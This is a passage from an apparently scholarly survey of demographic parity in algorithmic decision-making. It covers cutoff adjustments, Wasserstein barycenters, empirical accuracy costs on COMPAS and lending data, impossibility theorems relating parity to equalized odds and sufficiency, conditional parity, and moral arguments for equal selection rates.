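| Common cutoff | 16% | 50% | 72.8% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Parity | 42% | 42% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 66.6% |

The last minority applicant approved under parity has a 32% chance of repaying, and the last majority applicant has a 55% chance. Weighted by group size, these chances average 50%, so the lender would gain nothing by raising or lowering the common approval rate. Closing the 34-point gap in approval rates lowers accuracy by 1.3 points overall but by about five points among minority applicants, because the common rate is much closer to the majority's old rate than to the minority's.

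An institution can use separate cutoffs for each group even if it bought the model from a vendor and cannot change the model's training. But it has to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and US law prohibits employers from using such cutoffs on employment tests.

Exact parity can also require random selection. If many people have the same score, the institution may need a lottery among them to reach the intended rate. Narla found that Fairlearn's cutoff tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs because it chose randomly between cutoffs. Fixing the random seed makes the results reproducible, but whether an applicant near the cutoff gets in still depends on luck.

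### A common distribution of scores

Sometimes the institution needs a number, such as a predicted salary, and has no cutoff. Parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out how to achieve this with the smallest average squared change to the original predictions. Their formula for person x in group a is

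g(x, a) = Σ p_b Q_b(F_a(f(x, a))), summed over all groups b.

The method takes the original prediction f(x, a) and uses F_a to find the person's percentile within their own group a. It then uses Q_b to look up the prediction at that percentile in every group b, and averages these predictions, weighting each by p_b, group b's share of the population.

With two equally large groups of four people, this is easy to do by hand:

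| Rank within group | Group S | Group T | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Both groups end up with the same four scores, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but rankings between groups can change. The second person in S and the last person in T both start with 50 but end with 65 and 40, respectively. This is why Xu and Strohmer found that the most accurate adjustment for parity conflicts with treating people with equal predictions alike.

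Moving both groups to scores midway between them keeps the average squared change small. In the table it is about 144. If everyone received group T's scores instead, T's scores would stay the same, but the average would double to about 288. Keeping each group in its original order also limits the squared changes. If the two lowest scorers in S exchanged their new scores, so that 30 became 55 and 40 stayed at 40, their squared changes would add up to 625 instead of 325.

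The common distribution is called the Wasserstein barycenter. It has the smallest average distance to the groups, weighted by group size. This distance is like the earthmover distance, except that it squares how far each bit of probability moves. Because of the weighting, the barycenter lies closer to larger groups. If T were four times as large as S, the common scores would be 88, 74, 64 and 46.

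The formula first computes each applicant's percentile within their group, as race-norming does. It then converts that percentile back into the units of the prediction without changing the order, so an employer who hires the top fifth by either number hires the same people. In Cole's pool, the formula raises each minority prediction by 0.4 and lowers each majority prediction by 0.1. The penalty method approaches these same adjustments as λ grows without limit.

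### Accuracy costs in recent comparisons

A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies parity perfectly. According to *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), such a classifier is right 75.6% of the time on Adult, a standard dataset on American incomes, and 89.1% of the time on a law school dataset. Accuracy figures for other classifiers mean little without this baseline.

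This matters for Narla's results, which come from applying Fairlearn's cutoff tool to models in eight evaluations. Three of the clearest reductions were on law school records, where the models predicted who would pass the bar exam and the groups were racial:

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 1.0 point |
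| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 15.9 points |

The logistic regression fell from 91.3% accuracy to about 76.5%, well below what a constant prediction achieves on similar data. Parity cannot have required a loss that large, because a constant prediction also satisfies parity. Narla had set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, which counts the few people who fail as heavily as the many who pass. The original models had not used that goal, so the figures combine the effects of parity and the new goal, and Narla did not run the comparison that would separate them. The random forest's small loss is less impressive than it looks, since its final accuracy was close to that of predicting that everyone passes.

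On Folktables, a large survey of American incomes, gradient boosting's parity gap fell from 0.302 to 0.078 among racial groups with at least 30 people in the test data. The models tested on Folktables lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report a much larger loss of accuracy. They studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They used grid search to train one model for accuracy alone and another for parity between Black defendants and everyone else. Accuracy in matching COMPAS's own risk categories fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for others.

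They then compared both models with follow-up records of who reoffended. The percentages below come from their counts for 1,244 people:

| | Black, standard model | Black, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk | 65% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Correct predictions | 73% | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| Low risk, but reoffended | 107 people | 250 people | 124 people | 171 people |
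| High risk, but did not reoffend | 63 people | 2 people | 27 people | 1 person |

The parity model closed a 22-point gap by labelling nearly everyone low risk, so it barely distinguished between defendants. Labelling everyone low risk would have been correct for 58% of Black defendants and 71% of others.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the drop in measured accuracy is mostly not a real loss, because the records count rearrests and police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. That is a good reason to distrust the standard model's score, but a judge would still learn almost nothing about any defendant from the parity model. The result is also weak evidence of how much parity reduces accuracy in general, since separate cutoffs could have equalized the rates at a lower level and kept the ranking within each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that their findings could support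 abandoning automated risk assessment altogether, and their table seems to support that conclusion better than it supports the parity model.

In a 2023 study of mortgage applications by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, exponentiated gradient reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and about 6% more of the others. Accuracy fell by about three points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so many of its "errors" were approvals of people lenders had turned down, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

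A similar shift appeared in Narla's consumer lending data, where gradient boosting originally predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. The cutoff tool brought this ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% defaulted. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should therefore also report each group's selection rate before and after the adjustment.

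Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that adjusting a finished model's output usually gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Reweighing reliably narrowed gaps in selection rates but reduced accuracy somewhat, while exponentiated gradient and grid search kept accuracy but narrowed the gaps less. Their data was privacy-protected, so this ranking may not hold for other data. It also depends on the measure of fairness. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing methods on four standard datasets and found that they moved unfairness from one measure to another without improving all of them.

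### Missing groups, small samples and changing applicants

All these methods depend on knowing which group each person belongs to. Grazioso and colleagues note that this information may be missing or inferred from other data. Suppose a lender approves 30% of one group and 50% of another equally large group, but guesses the group wrongly for 20% of the people in each. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the approval rates in the guessed groups are 34% and 46%, a gap of 12 points instead of the real 20. If the lender guesses from something that also affects approval, such as a person's neighborhood, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

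Parity is harder to achieve for small groups, even when the data are complete. If a college sets its minority cutoff from 100 past applicants, aiming to select 20%, the true rate will typically be about four percentage points too high or too low by chance. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, for any data, the expected gap at the worst cutoff is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. To guarantee an expected gap of no more than 0.1, the college would need about 3,600 people from that group. Actual gaps will usually be much smaller than this bound, but few institutions have samples of that size for every minority.

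Tiny groups can also make a successful correction look like a failure. Narla's test data for COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With them included, the correction seemed to widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates under logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups of at least 30, the gap shrank from 0.385 to 0.187. Across all the evaluations, Narla first counted improvement in 9 of the 14 cases that started with a gap above 0.2. Leaving out the small groups raised the count to 13. Excluding these groups makes the measurement more reliable, but it leaves no check on how the model treats the people in them.

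A model can also satisfy parity on the records it was trained on and violate it on new ones. Random forests are prone to this because they fit their training records almost perfectly, so their scores on those records don't reliably show how they will score new people. In Narla's data on mathematics students, choosing cutoffs from the training records widened a random forest's gap between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the cutoffs from records held out of training, the gap fell to 0.007.

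Correcting a model that has almost no gap may widen the gap. The tool increased it in three of the four cases that started with a gap below 0.05, though usually only slightly. For agricultural loans, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031 with gradient boosting.

Cutoffs chosen to satisfy parity can stop satisfying it when a group's scores change. In Cole's pool, a minority cutoff of −0.16 selects 20% of a group whose average score is −1. If better schools raise that average to −0.7, the same cutoff selects 29%. If a recruitment drive brings in less prepared applicants and the average falls to −1.3, it selects 13%. The majority rate stays at 20% in both cases. Retraining the model can also break parity by changing what a given score means.

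Narla recommends monitoring the gap after deployment with a running total. In each period, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 would trigger the alert in the fourth period, although no single reading is alarming. Narla tested this only on simulated changes, where it took seven or eight periods to detect models that had met the target and then slipped, which would mean seven or eight years for a college that admits students once a year.

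## Unequal base rates and the conflict with accuracy and other criteria

Suppose a lender knew which of the 500 applicants in Cole's pool would repay and approved exactly those people. It would approve 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority, the base rates of repayment in the two groups. The lender would make no mistakes but would still violate demographic parity. To satisfy parity, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would default.

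One of the two main objections that Hardt and colleagues raised against parity in 2016 was that it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They argued that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". They proposed equalized odds instead, which always allows a perfect predictor because such a predictor selects everyone who would succeed and nobody who would fail, whatever their group.

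The objection is strongest when an institution wants to select everyone who would succeed. A college with 100 places cannot do that. With perfect foresight, it could admit 20 of the 31 minority applicants and 80 of the 200 majority applicants who would succeed, achieving parity with no failures. Parity causes failures only when the college admits more than 31% of each group. If the college also cares how well its students do, parity would worsen its results at lower admission rates, because more of the applicants who would do best are in the majority.

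The objection also takes the difference in outcomes as given. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) makes this explicit by limiting the objection to cases where the dependence between outcome and group is "unobjectionable". If the difference results from injustice, the case for matching it is much weaker.

### How much error parity requires

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, stated the objection as a lower bound on error. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, if a classifier satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

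The proof is short. In one group, let s be the selection rate and p the base rate. Let F be the share of the group that the classifier wrongly selects, and M the share that it wrongly rejects. Then s = p − M + F, so the distance between s and p is |F − M|, which cannot exceed the error rate, F + M. Under parity, s is the same in both groups, and therefore

error in a + error in b ≥ |s − p_a| + |s − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

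The last step holds because the distances from s to two points cannot add up to less than the distance between the points.

In Cole's pool the bound is 19 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.6% or more. A lender with perfect foresight could reach the bound exactly with any common approval rate from 31% to 50%:

| Approval rate in both groups | Error rate, minority | Error rate, majority | Wrong decisions |
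|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0% | 19% | 77 |
| 40% | 9% | 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 19% | 0% | 19 |

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. A lender minimizing wrong decisions would approve half of each group, and all 19 mistakes would be loans to minority applicants who would default.

For ordinary classifiers, the bound gives little indication of how much parity increases error. With the scores in Cole's pool and a common cutoff at 0, the lender already has error rates of 27% and 33%, which add up to about 60 points. Parity raises the sum to about 66. The bound of 19 holds in both cases but does not predict the increase.

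Zhao and Gordon found the same thing in an experiment on census data. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, so the bound was about 20 points. An ordinary neural network had an 18.9-point gap in selection rates and error rates that summed to 27.5 points. Training it against an adversary cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 29.5. A penalty ten times as large cut the gap to 2.8 points but raised the sum to 36.

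Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for approximate parity, in which the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the gap in selection rates. If the lender with perfect foresight is allowed a 10-point gap in approval rates, the minimum total falls from 19 points to 9.

### Biased and missing outcomes

All these error rates compare decisions with recorded outcomes. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement of an outcome may be "unreliable or biased". When it is, the bound means something quite different.

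Suppose that half of each group would succeed at college if graded fairly, but instructors wrongly fail 38% of those students in the minority group. The recorded base rates are then 31% for the minority and 50% for the majority. A classifier that correctly predicts who would succeed under fair grading satisfies parity, but measured against the records, it is wrong about 19% of the minority, which is exactly the minimum error the bound requires. A classifier that matches the records perfectly appears to make no errors, although it is wrong about those same students.

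*ABCFair* (2024) found a real case of this kind in a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. It trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when measured against those labels, but rose with fairness when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best trade-off did worse on the unbiased labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) likewise found that parity can be robust to biased labels in the disadvantaged group, and that a fairness rule sometimes increases a firm's expected utility when the training data are biased.

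These results show that bias in the records can account for an apparent loss of accuracy, but they don't show how often it does. *How to be fair?* (2024) offers a partial test. If the true outcomes satisfied parity and the only problem was wrong labels, the recorded data would have to meet a certain mathematical condition. The paper uses this condition to conclude that one of its datasets probably did not arise this way. An institution that blames biased records for its whole base-rate gap should therefore have evidence about those records.

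Outcomes can also be missing. A college sees grades only for the students it admits, and their success rates can differ greatly from the base rates of all applicants. With a common cutoff in Cole's pool, 74% of the admitted minority students and 76% of the admitted majority students succeed, so the college would see a gap of two points, while the gap among all applicants is 19 points. Under the half-and-half quota, it would see rates of 45% and 82%, a gap of 37 points. Missing outcomes can therefore make the conflict between parity and accuracy look smaller or larger than it is.

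*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to estimate other criteria from such incomplete records, and leaves out parity because parity does not depend on outcomes. But the college can't measure how much accuracy it would lose under parity without knowing how rejected applicants would have done.

### Parity and equalized odds

When base rates differ between groups, an institution can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only by ignoring everything that predicts the outcome.

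Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the selection rate among people who would succeed, and FPR (the false positive rate) the selection rate among people who would not. A group's overall selection rate is the average of these two, weighted by the base rate p:

s = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

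s_a − s_b = (p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR).

Parity makes the left side zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must then equal FPR, so, as in a lottery, people who would succeed are no more likely to get a place than people who would fail.

The equation also gives the size of the conflict. Cole's equal opportunity rule nearly satisfies equalized odds in the example pool, with a TPR of about 32% and an FPR of about 9%. The equation therefore predicts a gap in selection rates of about 0.19 × 0.23, or 4.5 points, which matches the rule's actual gap.

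*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves the same result for two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and labels that one can trust. Its second theorem starts from parity. If both groups have a selection rate q and their base rates differ, the only pair of error rates they can share is TPR = FPR = q. The paper illustrates this with 8,000 hypothetical mortgage applications, where 10% of younger applicants and 33% of more experienced workers would repay on time:

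| Point | Selection rate, younger / experienced | TPR, younger / experienced | FPR, younger / experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 34% / 43% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 26% / 10% |
| D | 35% / 35% | 80% / 45% | 30% / 30% |

Point A satisfies every criterion, but it is no better than a lottery. Point B has equalized odds without parity. At C and D the bank has parity and keeps one of the two rates equal. At C that rate is the TPR, so C also satisfies equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs.

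That combination can do more harm than good. Under parity in Cole's pool, applicants who would succeed have a better chance of admission if they belong to the minority (38% against 31%). The college already admits the highest scorers in each group, so it cannot raise the majority's chance without admitting more of the majority. It could achieve equal opportunity as well only by choosing less carefully among minority applicants, which would replace about two who would succeed with two who would fail and benefit only those two replacements.

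The proof depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose 30% of students in one group would fail, 40% would pass and 30% would earn a distinction, while in another group the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. If a college admits none of those who would fail, half of those who would pass and all of those who would earn a distinction, it admits 50% of each group. It satisfies parity and treats people with the same outcome alike, although its decisions are far from random. This works because the groups have the same average outcome and differ only in spread.

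### Parity and sufficiency

The conflict with sufficiency is stricter, because not even a lottery escapes it. Sufficiency for a decision means that a share v₁ of the people selected from each group succeed, and that a share v₀ of the people rejected from each group would have. A group's base rate is then

p = s × v₁ + (1 − s) × v₀.

Under parity, s is also the same in every group. Everything on the right side of the equation is then equal across groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The same argument works for a score, if we replace the two terms with an average over all its values, and for outcomes with more than two values. In each case, if a score or decision satisfies both criteria, the outcome is independent of group membership.

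In Cole's pool under parity, 59% of admitted minority students succeed, compared with 78% of admitted majority students. Among rejected students, 24% of the minority group and 43% of the majority group would have succeeded. Both gaps are about 19 points, the same as the gap in base rates. The college could shrink one gap by choosing different students within each group, but this would widen the other, because the average of the two gaps, weighted by the shares of students admitted and rejected, must equal the base-rate gap.

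Equalized odds and sufficiency conflict with each other as well. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all three conflicts for a score, given two groups with different base rates and a yes-or-no outcome:

- A score that satisfies parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome.
- A score that satisfies equalized odds and sufficiency predicts the outcome perfectly.
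- No score satisfies parity and sufficiency.

Darlington's equations for correlations conflict in much the same way, but the second result became well known only in 2016, during a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. The score could not have met both standards, because it was imperfect and the base rates differed.

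The perfect-predictor objection to parity is limited in practice. When base rates differ, equalized odds allows a perfect predictor and parity forbids one, but real predictors are imperfect, so an institution that replaces parity with equalized odds will have to give up sufficiency.

### When the criteria hold approximately

None of these proofs rules out a useful classifier that comes close to meeting two criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows the trade-off with graphs but does not put a limit on it. Smola and Smola do. They assume two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and unequal base rates, each strictly between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then, in each group,

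|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_a − p_b|.

The left side measures how well the decision separates people who would succeed from people who would not. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a lottery. To derive the bound, allow TPR and FPR to differ between groups in the earlier subtraction:

s_a − s_b = p_a(TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b).

The first two terms on the right together are at most ρ in absolute value, and the left side has absolute value ε. So the last term is at most ε + ρ in absolute value, and dividing by the base-rate gap gives the result for group b. Swapping the groups gives the result for group a.

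In Cole's pool the rules compare as follows, with everything in percentage points:

| Rule | Gap in selection rates (ε) | Larger gap in TPR or FPR (ρ) | Limit on TPR − FPR | Actual, minority | Actual, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 19.5 | 26 | None | 9 | 25 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.5 | 0.1 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 7 | 35 | 26 | 23 |

The conflict here is fairly mild. A college can keep most of the test's usefulness for the majority, and greatly improve it for the minority, while leaving a gap of 4.5 points in selection rates or 7 points in the chances of selection among those who would succeed. This is partly because the test is only moderately accurate. For a perfect predictor, TPR − FPR equals 1, so ε + ρ would have to be at least 19 points.

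Smola and Smola also proved that institutions can reach the limit with exact equalized odds (ρ = 0), up to the largest TPR − FPR that any such rule achieves. To do so, an institution starts with a rule that has equalized odds and ignores it for a random share of people. In the example pool, the college could apply the equal opportunity rule to a random half of the applicants and give everyone else a 20% chance in a lottery. That would halve the gap in selection rates to about 2.2 points, but also halve TPR − FPR to about 12. A rule with a TPR − FPR above the maximum for equalized odds has to give up equalized odds, and the best available trade-off then depends on the data.

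Smola and Smola tested methods for hiding group membership on three datasets of incomes and criminal records. Most of the methods fell well short of the mathematical limit, so they gave up more than necessary.

The theorem that gives Smola and Smola's paper its name is about checklists of criteria that compare the two groups' averages of some function of people's features. If the groups' features have different distributions, a model that passes every criterion on a finite list will still fail another criterion of this kind. They conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness. This conclusion seems weaker than it sounds, because the model may fail only criteria that nobody has a reason to care about, such as the average of a complicated function of age and commuting distance.

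### Conditional parity

Another response to unequal base rates is to compare selection rates only among people who are alike in relevant ways. Conditional parity requires

P(D = 1 | A = a, Z = z) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Z = z), for all groups a and b and every value z,

where Z stands for the factors that may legitimately affect the decision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces the idea to work in 2013 that tried to separate explainable differences from illegal discrimination. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes one way to impose it on pretrial detention. The court sorts defendants by factors such as prior convictions, then equalizes detention rates across races within each category, without changing the total detained in that category.

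Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, point out that several familiar criteria are special cases of conditional parity. It is demographic parity if Z is empty and equalized odds if Z is the outcome. In Cole's pool, making Z the outcome gives roughly the equal opportunity rule. If Z is the test score, the common cutoff passes, because it treats everybody with the same score alike. A college could defend any of these results as conditional parity by choosing a suitable Z.

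Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard example. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Ritov and colleagues recount that comparing men and women within departments instead revealed a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

A smaller example makes the disagreement exact. A university has 50 places in engineering and 10 in English, and 100 people apply to each:

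| | Applicants | Admitted under conditional parity | Admitted under overall parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, men | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Engineering, women | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| English, men | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| English, women | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| All men | 100 | 42 (42%) | 30 (30%) |
| All women | 100 | 18 (18%) | 30 (30%) |

With conditional parity, engineering admits half of each sex and English a tenth, but the university as a whole admits men at more than twice the rate of women. The only way to reach overall parity with the same number of places in each department is to admit every woman who applied to engineering and reject every man who applied to English.

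Most people would probably find the second policy less fair to individual applicants. But using conditional parity means accepting that engineering should have five times as many places. If the university gave each department 30 places and admitted 30% of the applicants of each sex in each department, it would satisfy both criteria. Someone who suspects that the university underfunds the subjects women choose should therefore not treat department as a legitimate factor, at least until the university has justified the difference in places.

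A factor can also stand in for the group itself. For decades, American car insurers charged more in minority neighborhoods. Ritov and colleagues note that comparing only drivers with the same zip code makes the test meaningless in a segregated city, because it permits insurers to charge more in those neighborhoods. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision makers can exploit the freedom to choose which factors count as legitimate. For example, an employer who counts uninterrupted employment as a legitimate factor could reject many mothers and still satisfy conditional parity.

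Leaving out a relevant factor can mislead too. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues object that this figure alone does not establish discriminatory policing, because the groups might use cannabis at different rates. They would compare charge rates among users instead. That is the right comparison for this question, but it requires a measure of use that does not come from arrests. If police search one group more often, their records will exaggerate that group's use and make the disparity among users look smaller than it is.

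The choice of factors therefore needs a justification from outside the statistics, as *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) also argues. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends leaving the choice to legal or subject experts. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) follows legal scholars who would have courts decide case by case.

More data of the same kind would not remove the need for this judgment. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios in which group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with a marker of group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment. Many people would accept wealth as a factor in lending and reject an ancestor's profession,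 but an auditor who has only the group, outcome and score for each applicant cannot tell which one the lender is using.

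## When equal selection rates are a reasonable aim

Data on group, outcome and score cannot show whether a gap in selection rates is fair. Defenders of demographic parity therefore have to explain where the gap comes from, or why its origin doesn't matter. Some think the groups hardly differ and the measurements are wrong. Others accept that the groups differ but attribute the difference to injustice, and a few would share the benefit equally whatever the cause.

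### Assuming equality or trusting the data

Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities an institution wants to judge from what it can observe. A college may care about intelligence and diligence but can see only test scores and grades. People who take the "what you see is what you get" view believe that scores and grades preserve the real differences between applicants. Those who take the "we're all equal" view believe that the underlying qualities are distributed nearly the same way in each group, so they attribute a large gap in scores between groups to measurement error.

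Friedler and colleagues express equality between groups as a very small earthmover distance between their underlying qualities. If the Lipschitz condition uses a distance that reflects those qualities, Theorem 3.3 of Dwork et al. implies that selection rates will be nearly equal. But the college can only measure distances between scores, and the groups' scores may be far apart.

A test can also exaggerate a difference that is partly real. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this, and observe that people who suspect bias often assume the groups are equal anyway, because nobody can see the underlying qualities. Not being able to see those qualities makes equality convenient to assume, but doesn't show that the groups are equal.

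Chung-Yan and Cronshaw's review of employment tests suggests an intermediate case, in which the gap in objectively measured performance is a tenth as large as the gap in scores. Suppose the same were true in Cole's pool, and the test still predicted performance equally well within each group. An employer who knew this and hired the 100 best prospects would take about 16% of the minority and 21% of the majority. These rates are much closer to parity than those under a common cutoff, but they still fall short of the four-fifths rule.

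### Amplifying a difference

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, ask which criterion suits each assumption. They say a procedure amplifies a disparity if the gap in its selection rates is larger than the gap in the quality it is supposed to predict. In Cole's pool, the lender that applies a common cutoff amplifies the disparity, because the gap is 34 points in approval rates and 19 points in repayment.

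That lender's score means the same thing for both groups, and its rule makes as many correct decisions as possible, but neither fact prevents the rule from amplifying a disparity. Yeom and Tschantz prove that applying a cutoff to a score that satisfies sufficiency can amplify a disparity without limit.

If one trusts the recorded outcomes, equalized odds prevents amplification of the gap between groups, because the gap in selection rates is then the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is at most 1. If one instead believes the groups are equal, the true gap is zero and only parity avoids amplification. The objection that parity rules out a perfect predictor then no longer applies, because a perfect predictor of the true quality would select the groups at equal rates.

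A wrong assumption about the gap in recorded success does harm either way. If unfair grading explains that gap entirely, the whole 4.5-point gap in selection rates under Cole's equal opportunity rule comes from amplifying the unfairness. If the difference in success is real, parity makes some errors unavoidable, as Zhao and Gordon proved.

Yeom and Tschantz also describe intermediate assumptions, with a parameter for how biased the data are. If bias accounts for half of the 19-point gap in the pool, a selection gap of up to 9.5 points would not amplify the true difference.

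Avoiding amplification is a weak safeguard when places are scarce. A college with 20 places could give them all to majority applicants in Cole's pool. The selection rates would be 0% for the minority and 5% for the majority, a gap far smaller than the gap in base rates. The direction of the gap also doesn't matter under the definition, so a lender that approved 50% of the minority and 31% of the majority would pass. Yeom and Tschantz say that their criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that amplifying a disparity may be fair when it benefits an oppressed group.

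### Real differences with unjust causes

Friedler and colleagues treat "the groups are equal" and "we should treat them as equal" as a single assumption because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate the two in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, and use "life's bias" to mean whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability.

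In an example from Binns, women have repaid loans less often than men. Perhaps lenders gave men more time to pay, so the records understate how reliable women are. Or perhaps more women than men are single parents and find repayment harder. Only the first explanation makes the records misleading, but women may not be responsible for the difference in either case. If people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for, both cases seem to call for correction.

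Hertweck and colleagues then ask whether all of life's bias is unjust. People who agree completely about the causes of a gap can answer differently, and therefore disagree about parity. Suppose parents in one culture more often read bedtime stories to their children, who later do better on tests. A luck egalitarian, who objects to any inequality that people are not responsible for, would want to correct the gap, but someone who thinks parents may always read to their children would not.

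This suggests that parity should be used exactly when groups have equal potential but biased measurement or unjust circumstances have made them look different. Hertweck and colleagues reject even this as a general rule, arguing that whether the differences are just does not settle whether to use parity. *Who Should Be Generated?* concludes from their analysis that it also matters what the decision gives people and what claims they have to it.

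An unjust difference between groups does not always justify equal selection rates. Suppose polluted housing has left 30% of one group needing treatment for asthma, compared with 10% of another group of the same size. The difference is unjust, but a clinic that treated 20% of each group would turn away a third of the sick people in the first and treat healthy people in the second. Parity works better as a remedy for injustice when being selected helps people recover what they lost, as a place on a training course might.

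Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, argue for correction using President Lyndon Johnson's image of a race in which one runner wears shackles. By the time the judges notice, that runner is 40 yards behind, and removing the shackles doesn't make the rest of the race fair. They also report the objection that other runners, such as the children of white working-class families, may be 10 or 20 yards behind for reasons that are also unfair.

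Parity by race does nothing for those runners. In Cole's pool, it amounts to adding a point to the score of every minority applicant, including those from wealthy families, and nothing to the score of a poor majority applicant. A college that knew what each applicant had overcome could adjust for that directly. Few colleges know this fully, so parity may be a reasonable substitute if group membership is a good guide to disadvantage.

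### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Often nobody knows how much of a gap in selection rates is unjust. Foulds and Pan argue that parity is then the safer choice, because wrongly imposing it harms the advantaged group, while wrongly leaving a gap alone harms the disadvantaged group, which usually has fewer resources to absorb the loss. They conclude that imposing parity is justified if the gap is at least as likely to be unjust as not, the loss of accuracy is small, and no other intervention fits better.

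Their premises support an even lower threshold. Let P be the probability that the gap is unjust, and let a loss to the advantaged group count w times as much as an equal loss to the disadvantaged group. Intervening has the lower expected harm when

P > w / (1 + w).

If the two losses count equally, the threshold is one half. If a loss to the advantaged group counts half as much, the threshold falls to one third.

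The argument is weaker in assuming that the two mistakes cause equal losses and that nobody else is affected. Borrowers can be harmed by loans they cannot repay, and patients can be harmed if a hospital hires less capable surgeons. The argument also treats a gap as wholly just or wholly unjust. If half of it is unjust, closing half may be better than either full parity or no change.

Foulds and Pan recommend partial corrections. They often choose the model with the smallest gap among those that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy. This limit can be too loose when one outcome is very common. On law school records like those Narla used, it would allow a model to do worse than predicting that everyone passes. They also suggest a more cautious option, which is to penalize a model only for making the gap larger than it is in the training data.

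Foulds and Pan wrote partly in response to Hardt, who had called any paper that adopts parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". They disagree with him less than it seems, because Hardt allowed that parity is reasonable in some applications. Foulds and Pan also advise against it where groups differ for legitimate reasons, where an unrelated factor explains the gap, or where the main harm comes from prediction errors.

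### Sharing a good whatever the differences

Foulds and Pan also defend equality for its own sake, a position close to the one Hunter and Schmidt attributed to supporters of quotas. If a parent had one toy and two children, one of whom had behaved slightly better, most people would still have the children take turns.

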